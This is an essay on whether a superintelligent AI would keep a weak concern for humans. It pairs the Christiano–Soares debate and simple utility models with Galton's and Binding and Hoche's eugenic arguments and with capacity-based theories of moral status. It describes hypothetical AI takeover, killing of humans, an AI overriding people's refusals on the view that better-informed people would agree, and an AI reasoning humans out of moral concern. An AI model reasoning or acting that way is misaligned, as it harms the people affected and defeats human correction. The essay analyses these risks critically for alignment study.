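# How an AI's reasoning about humans could reproduce eugenic-style exclusion

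## The hope that an AI would care a little about humans, and how reasoning could undo it

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. One of its older disputes is about what would happen to humans if that effort failed and a superintelligence, a system far better than people at almost every kind of thinking, took control of the world's resources for its own aims. On the bleakest view, it would have no use for people and would destroy them as a side effect of pursuing those aims. A more hopeful view is that an AI trained on human writing and rewarded for treating people decently would keep some small concern for them. That might be enough to spare them, since an AI with a whole solar system to exploit could leave Earth alone and give up very little.

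This hope depends on the AI's concern for humans lasting. An AI clever enough to run the world could examine its own values, and it might argue itself out of this one, much as eugenicists argued themselves out of equal concern for the people they called unfit. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so all claims about what one would want are conjecture, as are the probabilities researchers attach to them.

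### Christiano's case for a little kindness

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, set out this hope in a public exchange with Nate Soares, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano uses "kindness" to mean caring about whatever weak agents happen to exist and wanting them to get what they want. He measures it by the share of its resources that an agent would spend on this. He thinks people are slightly kind to cows in this sense. In his view, they care about what the actual cow wants, not just how cows look, and they kill cows for the sake of other things they care about. He expects humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on being kind to weak creatures overall.

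Christiano reads Soares and Yudkowsky as about 90% confident that kindness would make up less than a trillionth of an AI's preferences. In humans, the only intelligent minds anyone has been able to observe, it makes up more than a millionth. Christiano finds no strong reason to be so sure of a level a million times lower. Selection isn't one, because a trillionth part of kindness would use so few resources that neither evolution nor training would remove it. Whether an AI had that much would then be a matter of accident, and the messier its preferences are, the more chances there are for some small part of them to be kind. AI systems also learn by imitating humans, many of whom are kind, in a setting that rewards appearing kind.

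Christiano disputes that an AI would be so indifferent to humans that it would kill everyone for a trivial gain. But he still puts the chance that an AI takeover kills billions at around 50%, counting deaths from war during the takeover and from AIs that have some reason to want people dead. He thinks a takeover would be a grave and irreversible decision even if fewer people died. He also concedes that if developers train a system for long enough on tasks where kindness is a real handicap, it will eventually lose its kindness.

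Humans are only one species, so their example is weak evidence that an AI would care a little about us, and their record is mixed. People who set aside nature reserves also spend far more on eating animals than on protecting them. An AI that acquired a little of everything people value might also acquire a little of their enjoyment of power over others. Christiano answers that training gives an AI little to gain from spite. That is plausible, but like the hope for kindness, it is a guess about how training shapes minds.

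### The reply that care must be of exactly the right kind

Soares agrees with much of this. He thinks living humans would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI were willing to spend a trillionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents in precisely the right way. But he doubts that an AI would do it in the right way. It might satisfy people's preferences by granting wishes, in which case only the most careful wishers would survive and be well. It might also have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences includes letting the baby grow up.

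He doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense either. He might pay five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all the fish, but he would rather spend it on fish that also grew into something wiser and learned about friendship. Someone willing to put a few resources toward one goal tends to put them toward a similar goal they like better.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, in the online supplement to Soares and Yudkowsky's book, gives the general form of the objection. It distinguishes two easily confused kinds of AI. An AI with the whole of human values, correctly loaded but given a low weight, might well help humans once its other aims were nearly satisfied. But training that goes partly right produces an AI with some humanlike values and some gaps. The supplement argues that for people to get anything, the AI must care "in precisely the right way, at least a tiny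 amount".

Preferences also interfere with each other. Humans want to preserve nature, but a humanity with enough technology would probably change it, removing the parasites that eat animals alive and the mosquitoes that kill children. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would, by the same reasoning, want to change some things about them.

Christiano answered that ordinary helpers ask the creatures they are trying to help about a proposal, and try something else if the creatures hate it. Helpers don't need a finished theory of what the creatures would want after ideal reflection to notice that they would rather not be killed. Soares replied that he was worried about a slower process, in which creatures whose preferences aren't fully consistent might agree to every step and still arrive somewhere they would have rejected at the start.

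Christiano's argument seems stronger on whether an AI would kill people, since the wish to stay alive is about the easiest human preference to detect. Soares's is stronger on what would happen to people who were spared, and the exchange moved him somewhat toward thinking that a misaligned AI might keep people around and warp them. But Christiano's safeguard depends on the AI continuing to treat human objections as a reason to stop.

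### What a weak preference buys

A *weak preference* is a concern that an agent really has but gives very little weight against its other aims. An agent that cares a millionth as much about humans as about its other aims will sometimes, but not always, spend a millionth of its resources on them. A small model shows when it will.

Let an agent divide its resources between its main aim, which gets a share $x$, and humans, who get $1-x$. Let $e$ be the weight on humans, a small positive number (it has nothing to do with the base of natural logarithms). Suppose both aims have diminishing returns, so that each further unit is worth less than the one before:

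$$U(x) = \ln(x) + e\,\ln(1-x)$$

The agent does best where moving a little more in either direction gains nothing, that is, where $1/x = e/(1-x)$. Solving for the human share gives

$$1-x = \frac{e}{1+e}$$

With $e$ at one millionth, humans receive almost exactly one millionth of everything, which for a species confined to one planet could be riches.

Now suppose that both aims are linear, so that twice the resources always do twice the good:

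$$U(x) = x + e\,(1-x)$$

The agent gains 1 and loses $e$ for each unit it moves from humans to its main aim. As long as $e$ is below 1, it should move every unit, so humans get nothing whether the weight $e$ is 0.9 or a trillionth.

Only the shape of the human term matters here. Humans get a share of $e$ if the main aim is linear and the concern for them is logarithmic, but they get nothing if the main aim is logarithmic and the concern for them is linear. A logarithmic concern protects humans because the agent places a high value on the first small amount of resources spent on them, which it doesn't do under a linear concern.

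Perhaps neither shape fits survival, which is closer to all-or-nothing. Say that keeping humanity alive takes a fixed share $s$ of the agent's resources, that success is worth $e$, and that anything less is worth zero. If the main aim is linear, the agent keeps humanity alive when $e$ is greater than $s$. According to Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, keeping physical humans alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. That comes to well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. A weight of a millionth is more than a thousand times larger than that share, but a weight of a trillionth might be too small. Christiano's threshold is similar. He allows that at a trillionth an AI might store people's brains instead of keeping them alive, but at a billionth he doesn't think anyone has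 to die.

Sparing humans would still require an AI to give up a little. Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the biosphere holds a lot of energy. By a figure he quotes from memory, burning a square metre of it yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same patch. An AI could use that energy to move faster and so reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range. An agent with no concern for humans would take even that small gain. If an agent cared slightly about humans, Redwood Research expects that this would help mainly against deaths from industrial expansion and do little about other causes of death in a takeover.

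### Why smallness is no reason to drop a concern

*Reflection* is an agent's examination of its own values and beliefs, which may lead it to revise or reinterpret them. People do it when they ask whether they want the right things. A common hope is that a smart enough AI would arrive at good values through reflection. Soares and Yudkowsky reject this hope in *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* because an AI can judge its values only by the values it already has, and so will fix only what it currently counts as a flaw. Their main illustration, in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, is that evolution shaped people to spread their genes, yet people who reflect on this still follow what they already love and have a few children or none, rather than devoting their lives to donating sperm or eggs.

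The same reasoning also supports the hope that an AI would keep caring about humans. If the agent in the logarithmic model considers rewriting itself without its concern for humans, it has to judge the rewrite by its present values. The rewritten agent would put everything into the main aim, so $1-x$ would be zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. By the agent's present values, that is about as bad as possible. In the all-or-nothing version the loss is finite. Deleting the concern saves $s$ but loses $e$, which leaves the agent worse off in every case where it would otherwise have kept humans alive. (If keeping track of humans takes computing power, $s$ includes that too.) In the linear version the deletion gains nothing, because the concern wasn't taking any resources from the main aim.

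A coherent maximiser, an agent whose choices all serve one consistent set of values, has no reason to drop a value merely because it gives that value little weight. In the supplement's example, an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall approves of that goal because having it leads to more giant cheesecakes. An AI with a weak preference for human survival should approve of that preference for the same kind of reason.

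And yet Soares and Yudkowsky expect reflection to destroy any kindness that developers manage to instil, and write that an AI could undo the progress in an afternoon. The two claims are compatible if the AI that begins reflecting isn't yet a coherent maximiser. Its kindness might then be a trained impulse rather than a settled goal. Their example is curiosity. An AI might have an urge to explore without valuing that urge, and it could drop the urge once it can calculate directly how much a piece of information is worth. Humans value curiosity for itself, but they needn't have. Soares and Yudkowsky say they know people who trace their adult outlook to a single thought they had at the age of five, six or seven, and might easily never have had.

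Human values can also change under argument. The same pages mention people who at first saw no reason to care about slavery, since the slaves were not of their tribe, but came to think within one lifetime that it mattered. These people changed whom they ultimately cared about, and a mind that can widen its concern in this way can presumably narrow it too. However, something would have to cause the narrowing, and the fact that an AI cares only a little about humans would not be enough by itself.

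### Four ways to reason a concern away

A weak preference protects humans only if four conditions hold, and reasoning can undo any of them: the agent must keep the preference, count humans among the beings it covers, devote some resources to it despite competing claims, and correctly understand what humans want.

An agent *abandons the preference as an error* when it decides that it should never have had the preference, and sets $e$ to zero. Suppose a system finds that its gentleness toward people began as a rule of thumb for earning their approval during training. It no longer needs approval and has no attachment to the rule, so it discards the rule. Knowing where a value came from doesn't oblige anyone to give it up (people know roughly why they love their children), so only an agent that didn't value kindness as an end would discard it for this reason.

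An agent *reclassifies humans as outside the preference* when it cares as much as before but concludes that its concern was never about humans. Suppose an AI that cares about persons comes to believe that a person, properly understood, is a mind that can plan over centuries and inspect its own workings, and so concludes that humans are not persons. This is close to eugenic-style exclusion, which withdraws equal concern from a group by ranking its members on a trait and making their claims depend on their rank.

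An agent that reasoned its way out of caring about humans might not experience the change as a loss of kindness. One participant in the debate with Christiano compared this to how modern people regard the old sky gods. They do nothing for the gods, and they don't feel they have given up a value, because "god" stopped being a category they could use. A mind with better concepts might likewise stop being able to use "weak agent" and "preference" as categories. Christiano doubts that people, given time to reflect, would give up nearly all of their kindness to existing creatures, and there is some evidence on whether reflection tends to widen concern.

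An agent *lets other claims outweigh the preference* when it still cares about humans but gives more weight to something else. In the model, this can happen without any change in $e$. Suppose an AI begins with diminishing returns on human welfare and so gives humans their share of $e/(1+e)$. It then encounters an argument, familiar from utilitarian ethics, that a billion happy minds are exactly a thousand times better than a million and that to feel otherwise is a failure of imagination. It accepts the argument and stops applying diminishing returns. If the matter that supports humans could run a greater number of happy digital minds, the human share falls to zero, although the AI cares about each human as much as before. Christiano would object that this sort of impartial maximising is peculiar to utilitarians and that most people don't think this way. That may be true, but an AI that reads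 philosophy will come across the argument, and no one knows enough about its mind to say whether it would be persuaded.

An agent *discounts the evidence of what humans want* when it still means to give people what they want but stops believing what they tell it. Suppose an AI offers to move everybody out of their bodies and into a simulation, which takes fewer resources to run, and people refuse. The AI decides that the refusal comes from an evolved fear of death that doesn't apply here, concludes that better-informed people would agree, and goes ahead. Christiano relies on the rule of asking the beneficiaries and trying something else if they object. That rule fails in this case, even though the AI would say it is following it. An AI does need to distinguish people's mistakes from their wishes, and it would serve them badly if it never tried.

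One reason to distinguish outweighing, reclassification and discounting is that they respond to different remedies. Giving the AI a stronger concern for humans, a larger $e$, helps against outweighing. It does nothing against reclassification, since even a weight of one half on concern for persons doesn't help beings the AI doesn't count as persons. It may make discounting more harmful, because the AI would devote more resources to help that nobody wants.

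### An AI that never cared, and one that cares about the wrong thing

All four ways start with an AI that cares a little about people, whereas some of the most pessimistic arguments concern an AI that never did.

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, imagines a superintelligence enclosing the Sun in solar collectors. Leaving a gap so that daylight still reached Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sunlight it could collect. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's 170 billion dollar fortune is $77.18, which he won't give you. Yudkowsky explicitly limits the comparison to goals the rich party doesn't care about. Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted, and a superintelligence that wanted humans alive could keep them alive on about 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

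In the model, this is the case where $e$ is exactly zero from the start, so there is no preference to reason away. Because the argument assumes this, it is no evidence that a weak preference would fail. It does refute the idea that Earth is safe simply because the solar system is large.

The other related case is an AI whose care is distorted before it does any reflecting. Soares and Yudkowsky describe several possibilities, which they call illustrations and not predictions. An AI might govern humanity forever by the values of the 2020s, when its training began. It might count all living things as people almost equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. It might put everyone's digitised brain into a simulation and not intervene, even as the first people to master the controls became permanent dictators. Some of these outcomes resemble the results of reclassification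 or discounting, but here the fault comes from training rather than from a later argument. The AI never cared about people in a way they would welcome, so protecting its values from revision would preserve the mistake.

It may be hard to tell from an AI's behavior whether it has a real but weak preference, a distorted one, or only a habit of pleasing people. Present systems act considerately much of the time, but the book's supplement warns against concluding that an AI that behaves nicely 95 percent of the time is 95 percent nice. An earlier essay, *niceness is unnatural*, argues that many drives could have served the same purpose as kindness in human ancestors without being kind. If that also holds for training, all three could produce the same conduct for as long as the AI depends on human approval.

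## How eugenicists argued people out of equal concern

Eugenics was a movement to improve human populations by influencing who has children. Francis Galton, the English scientist who coined the word in 1883, meant eugenics to be both a science and a social cause (Wilson, *Eugenics and Philosophy*, 2017). The movement peaked in the 1920s and led American authorities to force or pressure thousands of people into sterilisation.

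Many eugenicists believed in ordinary morality and thought they were applying it. They published their reasoning, so readers can find where they stopped applying equal concern, the principle of giving the same weight to the same interest, whoever has it. An AI that reclassified humans as outside its concern for persons would be doing something similar, though we can only guess whether it would use similar arguments.

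The eugenic argument has five steps. The eugenicist picks a trait and a way of measuring it, ranks people by it, makes their claims on others depend on their rank, treats objections as symptoms of the supposed defect, and gives the decision to experts whom nobody can effectively challenge. This is a reconstruction from two texts, and Galton's contains only some of the steps. In the other, *Die Freigabe der Vernichtung lebensunwerten Lebens* (*Permitting the Destruction of Life Unworthy of Living*, 1920), the German jurist Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche argued that the law should allow the killing of some incurable patients. Their essay provoked a lot of opposition at the time and later influenced the Nazi programme that killed disabled people.

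### A trait, a measure and a ranking

In a 1901 lecture, which he reprinted in *Essays in eugenics* (1909), Galton sorts people by "civic worth", a blend of character, disposition, energy, intellect and physical power. He never defines it precisely, and at one point writes "however that term may be defined", but he assumes that it follows the normal distribution, the bell curve that fits measurements such as men's heights. He divides the population into classes one unit wide, where a unit is the distance above the average that a quarter of the population exceeds. Classes above the average get capital letters, and those below get small letters. Of every 10,000 people, 2,500 fall in class r, just below average, then 1,613 in s, 672 in t, 180 in u, and 35 in v or lower.

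Galton measured civic worth using Charles Booth's survey of London, which had sorted Londoners largely by their earnings. Booth's lowest two groups, the very poor who lived on casual work and the "criminals, loafers", made up 94 of every thousand people. If civic worth followed a bell curve, Galton's classes t and below would hold 89. He took the rough match, here and higher up the scale, as a sign that it did, and concluded that everyone from t downward was "undesirable".

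The match between Galton's classes and Booth's proves very little. Booth's groups don't correspond to fixed intervals of civic worth, so their sizes depend on where he drew the lines between incomes, and Galton admits to taking liberties with the figures. Galton's classes are also defined by distance from the average, so on a bell curve about 9% of any population will count as undesirable, however healthy, clever and honest everybody becomes.

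Galton's argument also depended on low social rank being inborn. He quotes Booth's remark that the lowest class was "hereditary to a very considerable extent". But in the same passage Booth hopes that the class will become less hereditary, which suggests he meant that children grow up in their parents' circumstances, not that they inherit their rank biologically. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many eugenicists similarly assumed that poverty, vagrancy and prostitution were genetic traits.

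Hoche chose a narrower trait, which he called "mental death". He describes a mentally dead person as having no clear ideas, feelings or acts of will, no emotional ties to other people and, most importantly, no consciousness of self. He includes some patients in the last stages of dementia or psychosis, and people with severe brain damage from birth or early childhood. He places them at an intellectual level otherwise found only far down among the animals. He writes that doctors have many scientific criteria for recognising that such a patient cannot improve, but he doesn't describe them. Criteria for whether a patient will improve also wouldn't show what that patient feels now.

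### From a rank to a claim

A ranking by itself need not hurt anyone, since schools rank their pupils and still owe all of them an education. Galton went further and attached a price to rank. He cited the statistician William Farr, who had valued an average baby born to an Essex labourer's wife at five pounds by setting the child's expected lifetime earnings against the cost of keeping it. Galton thought that a baby of his highest class would be worth thousands of pounds, and that such estimates should determine how much the nation could properly spend on favouring that baby's parents. At the other end of the scale, he endorsed the view that the state should segregate habitual criminals and deny them any chance to have children, which he thought would cause "no unwarrantable hardship".

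Binding asked whether some human lives have so far lost "the quality of legally protected entities" that they are of no further value to anyone. Hoche's answer is the most careful reasoning in either text. He observed that the law punished killing on request much less severely than murder, partly because the victim had given up the claim to life. He inferred that a wrongful killing violates a claim that the victim inwardly makes. He argued that people he called mentally dead can't make such a claim, so killing them doesn't violate one, and the law shouldn't treat it like other killings.

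Hoche's argument assumes that only those who can inwardly make a claim have one, but a newborn can't make one either. Hoche says that no doctor would diagnose permanent mental death in the second or third year of a child's life, because the prognosis is still uncertain. On this reasoning, the child is protected by its future and not by anything it can do now. If a future capacity is enough to ground a claim, then being unable to make one now doesn't remove it, and Hoche needs a further argument that he doesn't supply.

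In this argument, cost becomes decisive only after the patients' claim to equal concern has been rejected. Using a survey of German institutions, Hoche put the average cost of care at 1,300 marks per person per year. For the roughly 20,000 to 30,000 patients he called "ballast existences", that comes to between 26 and 39 million marks a year.

### What became of objections

The clearest example of treating an objection as a symptom comes from outside eugenics. Samuel Cartwright, an American doctor, claimed that slaves who ran away had a disease that made them run.

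Binding and Hoche claimed that some people had nothing to say, and took their silence as proof that they had no will in the matter. Binding writes that the incurably "idiotic" have no will either to live or to die, so killing them overrides no will. He does set a limit, and seems sincere about it. He says the law must respect everyone's will to live, even that of the sickest and most useless, and must never allow anyone to kill a feeble-minded person who is happy. But his procedure does very little to enforce this limit. The committee he proposes has to establish that a patient is incurable and, in some cases, that the patient can consent. He doesn't ask it to find out whether a patient diagnosed with idiocy wants to live, because he treats the diagnosis as settling that question.

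Patients who could speak didn't necessarily fare better. Hoche mentions people with curable mental illnesses who demand to die, and says this wish deserves no consideration because it comes from the illness. Here the rule protects the patient, and most doctors would accept some version of it. But if a diagnosis is enough to set aside what a person wants, only good sense stops a doctor from dismissing the patient's other wishes too.

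Relatives had a little more say. Binding would let a mother object to the killing of her child if she took over the care herself or paid for it. Hoche expected the wider public to resist mostly out of feeling, such as dislike of anything new, religious scruples and sentimentality. He called pity for the "mentally dead" an error in thinking, in which people project their own inner life onto a creature that has none. People do sometimes make that mistake, but Hoche gave no way to distinguish a sentimental objection from a sound one, so he could dismiss any objection made out of sympathy for a patient without considering whether it was sound.

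### Experts whom nobody could correct

Binding's committee would consist of two doctors and a jurist, all of whom would have to agree. They could examine the patient and hear witnesses, and neither the person applying for permission nor the patient's own doctor could serve on the committee. These are real precautions, but Binding provides no appeal and nobody to argue the patient's side.

Hoche claims that doctors can identify the mentally dead with 100 percent certainty, and that only a layman could worry about it. Binding, by contrast, concedes that the committee will make mistakes, though hardly ever about lifelong idiocy. He thinks a mistake would be very hard to prove afterwards, because nobody could show that the dead patient would have survived. He adds that humanity loses so many people through error that one more or less scarcely matters. If mistakes are that hard to prove, a committee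 could keep making the same one indefinitely without finding out.

Hoche writes that German doctors had no written moral code and based their sense of duty largely on their colleagues' opinions. He says that once people generally accepted killing incurable patients as good for the public, medical ethics would contain no argument against it.

Galton was more open to correction. He wanted students and tutors to vote on which young people showed the most promise, and an independent committee to make the final choice. He admitted that nobody knew how well promise in youth predicts achievement in later life, and he criticized the universities for not investigating it. But he did not ask for a comparable study before segregating habitual criminals.

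### Buchanan on how good principles went wrong

The usual account is that eugenicists put the public good above individual rights. Hektoen International (2019), a medical humanities journal, for example, describes sterilisation laws as having "superseded individual human rights". On this account, the lesson would be that people need a firmer belief in rights.

In his 2007 article *Institutions, Beliefs and Ethics*, the philosopher Allen Buchanan rejects this account. He argues that defenders of coercive eugenics could keep believing in rights because false factual beliefs changed how they applied those rights. Most people accept that rights may be overridden in a catastrophe, and eugenicists believed that reproduction by people they considered unfit was a catastrophe. Most people also accept that a society may defend itself, and eugenicists saw these people as a threat to their society. A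 third group of arguments concerns *moral status*, which a being has if its interests count for their own sake. Eugenicists who argued this way granted that people have rights but denied that the group in question had the moral status on which rights depend.

These false beliefs spread because people trusted the experts who vouched for them. Buchanan (2009), in *Philosophy and public policy*, argues more generally that people depend on others for most of what they believe, and that anyone who can supply them with false facts can turn their good moral principles to bad ends.

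Binding and Hoche's essay supports much of this. Binding begins from the principle that every person is sovereign over his or her own life. Hoche takes care to argue that no claim is violated. He also argues from emergency, comparing Germany after the First World War to a difficult expedition with no room for people of half, quarter or eighth strength. In more prosperous times, he says, the question of their cost hadn't been urgent. In a 1919 book on dying, Hoche had called it an indispensable requirement of medical ethics that a doctor easing a patient's death must not shorten the patient's life. A year later he wrote that he would gladly change the sentence to say that this *used to be* a requirement.

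But Hoche also wanted people to feel how insignificant a single life is beside the interests of the whole, which is almost word for word the usual account. In an online discussion of Buchanan's article in 2020, Phil Reed objected that Buchanan shows only that eugenics was compatible with a belief in rights, when he needs to show that the belief contributed to it. Reed also thought that overriding rights in an emergency is ultimately a utilitarian argument, and that the talk of catastrophe may have been a rationalisation. He seems right that Buchanan's evidence can't settle how sincere the eugenicists were.

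Another difficulty is that Hoche wasn't deferring to anyone, since he was himself the expert. And even if every factual claim he made about his patients were true, his conclusion would still require the premise that a being unable to make a claim to life doesn't have one. No discovery in psychiatry could refute that. Buchanan's explanation works much better for Galton, whose case collapses if poverty isn't inborn. (Whether an AI's case against humans would need false facts too is a separate question.)

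*Knowing what justice means and being committed to it*, a reply to some of Buchanan's other work, asks how firmly people can grasp justice if false beliefs can blind them to injustice. The question is somewhat apt for Hoche. He had treated patients for more than a generation, and someone who firmly believed in their equal worth would presumably have wanted better evidence before declaring that there was no person there.

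### Would attention to institutions have helped?

In *Social moral epistemology and the tasks of ethics*, Buchanan (2010) proposes a remedy he calls social moral epistemology, the study of how institutions and individuals' virtues and vices together shape belief. He wants ethicists to spend less effort on finding correct principles and more on studying how people come to hold the beliefs that corrupt them.

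Stephen Kershnar, a philosopher who took part in the same discussion, answered that Buchanan never shows that this would have worked. Even if the intellectual case for eugenics went wrong through bad science and confusion about rights, Kershnar found no conceptual or empirical argument that it would have gone better if people had paid attention to institutions. If scholars are to check dangerous ideas with special care, somebody must also decide which ideas are dangerous. Buchanan would pick claims about race and intelligence, while his opponents might pick socialism. Kershnar wanted a reason to believe that the people choosing would do better than ordinary academic debate already does.

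He is right about the gap. The claim is about what would have happened if history had gone differently, and supporting it would require something like a comparison between countries that had the same science but different institutions. The reception of Binding and Hoche's essay also somewhat supports him, because the essay was influential even though critics publicly opposed it.

Even if the objection is right, Binding's committee lacked an advocate for the patient, an appeal, and any means of discovering its own mistakes, and a reader can see these faults in the text without hindsight. Fixing them might not have saved anyone, but it would have created several chances to do so, and it wouldn't have required anyone to decide which research is dangerous. Kershnar argued that Buchanan must propose either something quite different from normal scholarly exchange, which he hasn't described, or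 small changes that don't deserve a new name. Giving the people being judged somebody who can contest the verdict is a substantial change, and debate among scholars doesn't provide it.

Kershnar's views show that a eugenic conclusion can survive even after its factual errors are corrected. He thinks coercive eugenics was wrong because it was coercive, yet he defends sterilising people with severe cognitive disabilities, particularly where a guardian consents, on the ground that others already make most of their decisions for them. Carrie Buck, whose sterilisation the US Supreme Court upheld in *Buck v. Bell*, may not have been disabled, but Kershnar says this is beside the point.

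### What counts as eugenic-style exclusion

*Eugenic-style exclusion* is withdrawing equal concern from a group by an argument that ranks its members on a trait and makes their claims depend on their rank. A little notation makes this more exact. Let $b$ be what a person stands to gain or lose, $r$ the person's rank on the trait, and $w(r)$ the weight that an agent gives to a person of that rank. The strength of the person's claim is then

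$$c = w(r)\,b$$

Under equal concern, the weight $w$ is 1 for everybody. An agent practises eugenic-style exclusion when an argument from the ranking leads it to set $w$ lower for some people than for others. Hoche sets $w$ at zero for people he calls "mentally dead", and Galton raises it with "civic worth". Dismissing objections and shielding the experts make the exclusion much harder to reverse, but they aren't part of the definition, because an agent could exclude people openly and allow an appeal.

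Hatred is different, because someone who hates a group wants its members to suffer and doesn't need a ranking to justify it. He may even think them cleverer than he is. If he learns that they rank high on the trait he values most, he will go on hating them, whereas a sincere eugenicist would have to recognise their claims again. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, and Binding himself warned that "hatred can also assume the mask of compassion".

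An indifferent agent gives a group no weight and has no argument for doing so. One example is a superintelligence that takes humans' sunlight because it never cared about them, and so had no concern to withdraw.

Unintended statistical bias is an error in $b$. Suppose a hospital estimates how ill its patients are from what they spent on treatment last year. It will underestimate the illness of people who couldn't afford treatment, even if it cares about everyone equally. Once it learns of the error, it has good reason to fix it. A biased measure can still feed an exclusion, as Booth's income groups did for Galton. But unequal results alone don't show that an agent, human or artificial, has excluded anyone. One also has to know how the agent produced those results and what it does when it learns that they are unequal.

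### Two hard cases: triage and genetic screening

Emergency triage resembles most of the five steps, since doctors rank patients, give scarce treatment to those near the top, and allow very little argument. But fair triage ranks patients by $b$, meaning how urgent their need is or how much the treatment would help them. If a patient would die even with the last ventilator, doctors give it to someone else because it wouldn't help her. If another machine that could help her arrives, she has as strong a claim to it as anyone. Triage becomes exclusion if doctors pass over a patient with an intellectual disability who would benefit as much as the next person, because they think a life like hers matters less.

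Hoche relied on examples very like triage. He pointed out that surgeons accept that some of their patients will die so that most may recover, and that polar explorers have sacrificed one man to save the rest. But surgical patients agree to the operation and hope to benefit, and nobody knows beforehand which of them will die. The people Hoche had in mind would neither agree nor benefit, and their doctors would select them individually. Scarcity can explain why someone goes without treatment, but to conclude that killing them wrongs nobody, Hoche had to lower $w$.

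Voluntary genetic screening is a harder case, as when a couple having a child by IVF test their embryos to avoid one with a disease that kills in infancy. In *A not so new eugenics*, Robert Sparrow describes how defenders of such choices distinguish them from the old eugenics. They say the new kind uses good science, aims at the welfare of individuals and respects their rights, while the old kind was unscientific, coercive and concerned with the race. Sparrow doubts that the two differ so much.

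Coercion seems to be the wrong test for exclusion. *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics* argues that most eugenicists didn't set out to coerce anybody. Galton thought that encouraging the best families to have children was far more important than preventing the worst from doing so, and his main tools were dowries, diplomas, honours and help with housing. Nobody would have had to accept them, but they would still have made people's claims to public help depend on their class of civic worth. They therefore count as exclusion under the definition, though a mild form.

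If embryos have no claims of their own, the couple don't exclude anybody. They are choosing which child to have, and they can do that while giving every living person with the disease the same weight as before. If embryos have full moral status, the couple are ranking beings with claims and discarding some because of a trait, which is much closer to exclusion. The definition can't settle which view is right, because it presupposes an answer to who has claims. On either view, an insurer or a government would meet the definition of exclusion if it later cut support for living people with the disease on the grounds that their parents could have avoided having them.

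## Ranking humans by mental capacity

Someone accused of exclusion can always answer that the beings in question never had equal claims. Most people would give that answer about pigs. They think a pig matters a little and a person matters much more, and if you ask them why, they usually point to a difference between the two minds. Philosophers have turned this thought into careful theories, and an AI far cleverer than people could apply them to us:

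1. A being's moral status depends on its mental capacities.
2. Status rises with the degree of those capacities.
3. The AI has those capacities to a far higher degree than any human does.
4. So human claims count for little beside the AI's own.

Unlike Galton's, this argument doesn't depend on a mistake about heredity. A superintelligence is by definition better than humans at thinking. We can only guess whether one would ever argue this way, but respectable philosophers have defended the first two premises in print.

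In the notation for the strength of a claim, $c = w(r)\,b$, the rank $r$ is now a being's mental capacity, and the dispute is about the shape of $w$. On a *threshold view*, every being above some level $t$ has equal moral status:

$$w(r) = 1 \quad \text{whenever } r \ge t$$

On a *scalar view*, $w$ keeps rising as $r$ rises, so a physicist, a schoolboy who struggles with fractions and a superintelligence each have a different status. A threshold view gives them the same status if all three are above $t$.

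### Who accepts which premise

Peter Singer, whose *Animal Liberation* appeared in 1975, denies that status rises with capacity. Selter's review of Shelly Kagan's book *How to Count Animals, More or Less*, published under the same title, links Singer with the view that like interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them. In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, an overview of his book, Kagan calls the position *unitarianism* because it recognises only one kind of moral status. For a unitarian, $w$ is 1 for every being that has interests. A being needs some mental capacity to have interests, but more capacity adds nothing to its status.

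Capacity can still matter through $b$, since a unitarian may treat two beings differently when they have different things at stake. Crooked Timber's *More untimely stuff about disability* (2008), by a critic who had just attended a conference with Singer, lists him among people who treat cognitive capacity as a valid measure of moral status. This is compatible with unitarianism if cleverer beings usually have more to lose. An AI with plans for the next million years could claim that it would lose more by dying than a human would, while still giving everyone's interests the same weight.

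Kagan accepts that status depends on capacity and rises with it. He reasons that the features underlying status come in degrees, so without some special explanation, one would expect beings with more of them to count for more. He also accepts that there could be "superior beings" with a higher status than ours, which he finds humbling but not unacceptable. These views don't commit him to the AI's conclusion. He ranks animals below people but still calls our treatment of them "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions". By the same reasoning, a being could outrank humans and still owe them a great deal.

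In *Challenges to Human Equality*, Jeff McMahan (2008) argues that if we owe some individuals more than we owe any animal, it must be because of their higher psychological capacities. So he accepts that status depends on capacity, but it is less clear whether he thinks status keeps rising with capacity. He has discussed respectfully, without endorsing it, an "equal wrongness thesis", which holds that wrongfully killing a person is equally wrong whether the victim is old or young, clever or stupid, so long as the victim is above a threshold of self-consciousness and minimal rationality.

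He has also argued that beings who rank above persons are possible. Agar (2012) reports in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* that the argument rests on inviolability, the protection that persons have against being sacrificed for others. This protection isn't absolute, since it might be right to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear power plant to stop the reactor from destroying a town. Another being's protection might give way only when more lives are at stake than it would take to override ours, which would make that being less violable than we are.

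Allen Buchanan, who blamed eugenics largely on false beliefs, denies that moral status keeps rising with mental capacity. In *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009), he considers whether technology could turn people into *post-persons*, beings with a higher moral status than persons. He thinks everyone with the characteristics sufficient for being a person has the same moral status. On this view, someone who reasoned far better than we do would be an enhanced person rather than a post-person. Buchanan can therefore accept that moral status depends on mental capacity and that an AI has vastly more of it than humans, and still deny that the AI has a higher moral status.

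### Marginal cases

Any theory that bases status on capacity must account for humans who have very little of it. In the *argument from marginal cases*, the question is which capacity puts every human above every animal. McMahan considers the usual candidates, such as self-consciousness, rationality and language, and finds that some humans lack each one. People with severe dementia once had these capacities, and newborn babies will develop them. But some people with profound impairments from birth have never had them and seem to have no potential to, and their abilities may be no greater than those of some animals. Anyone who bases status on capacity must therefore either raise the status of those animals or lower the status of those humans.

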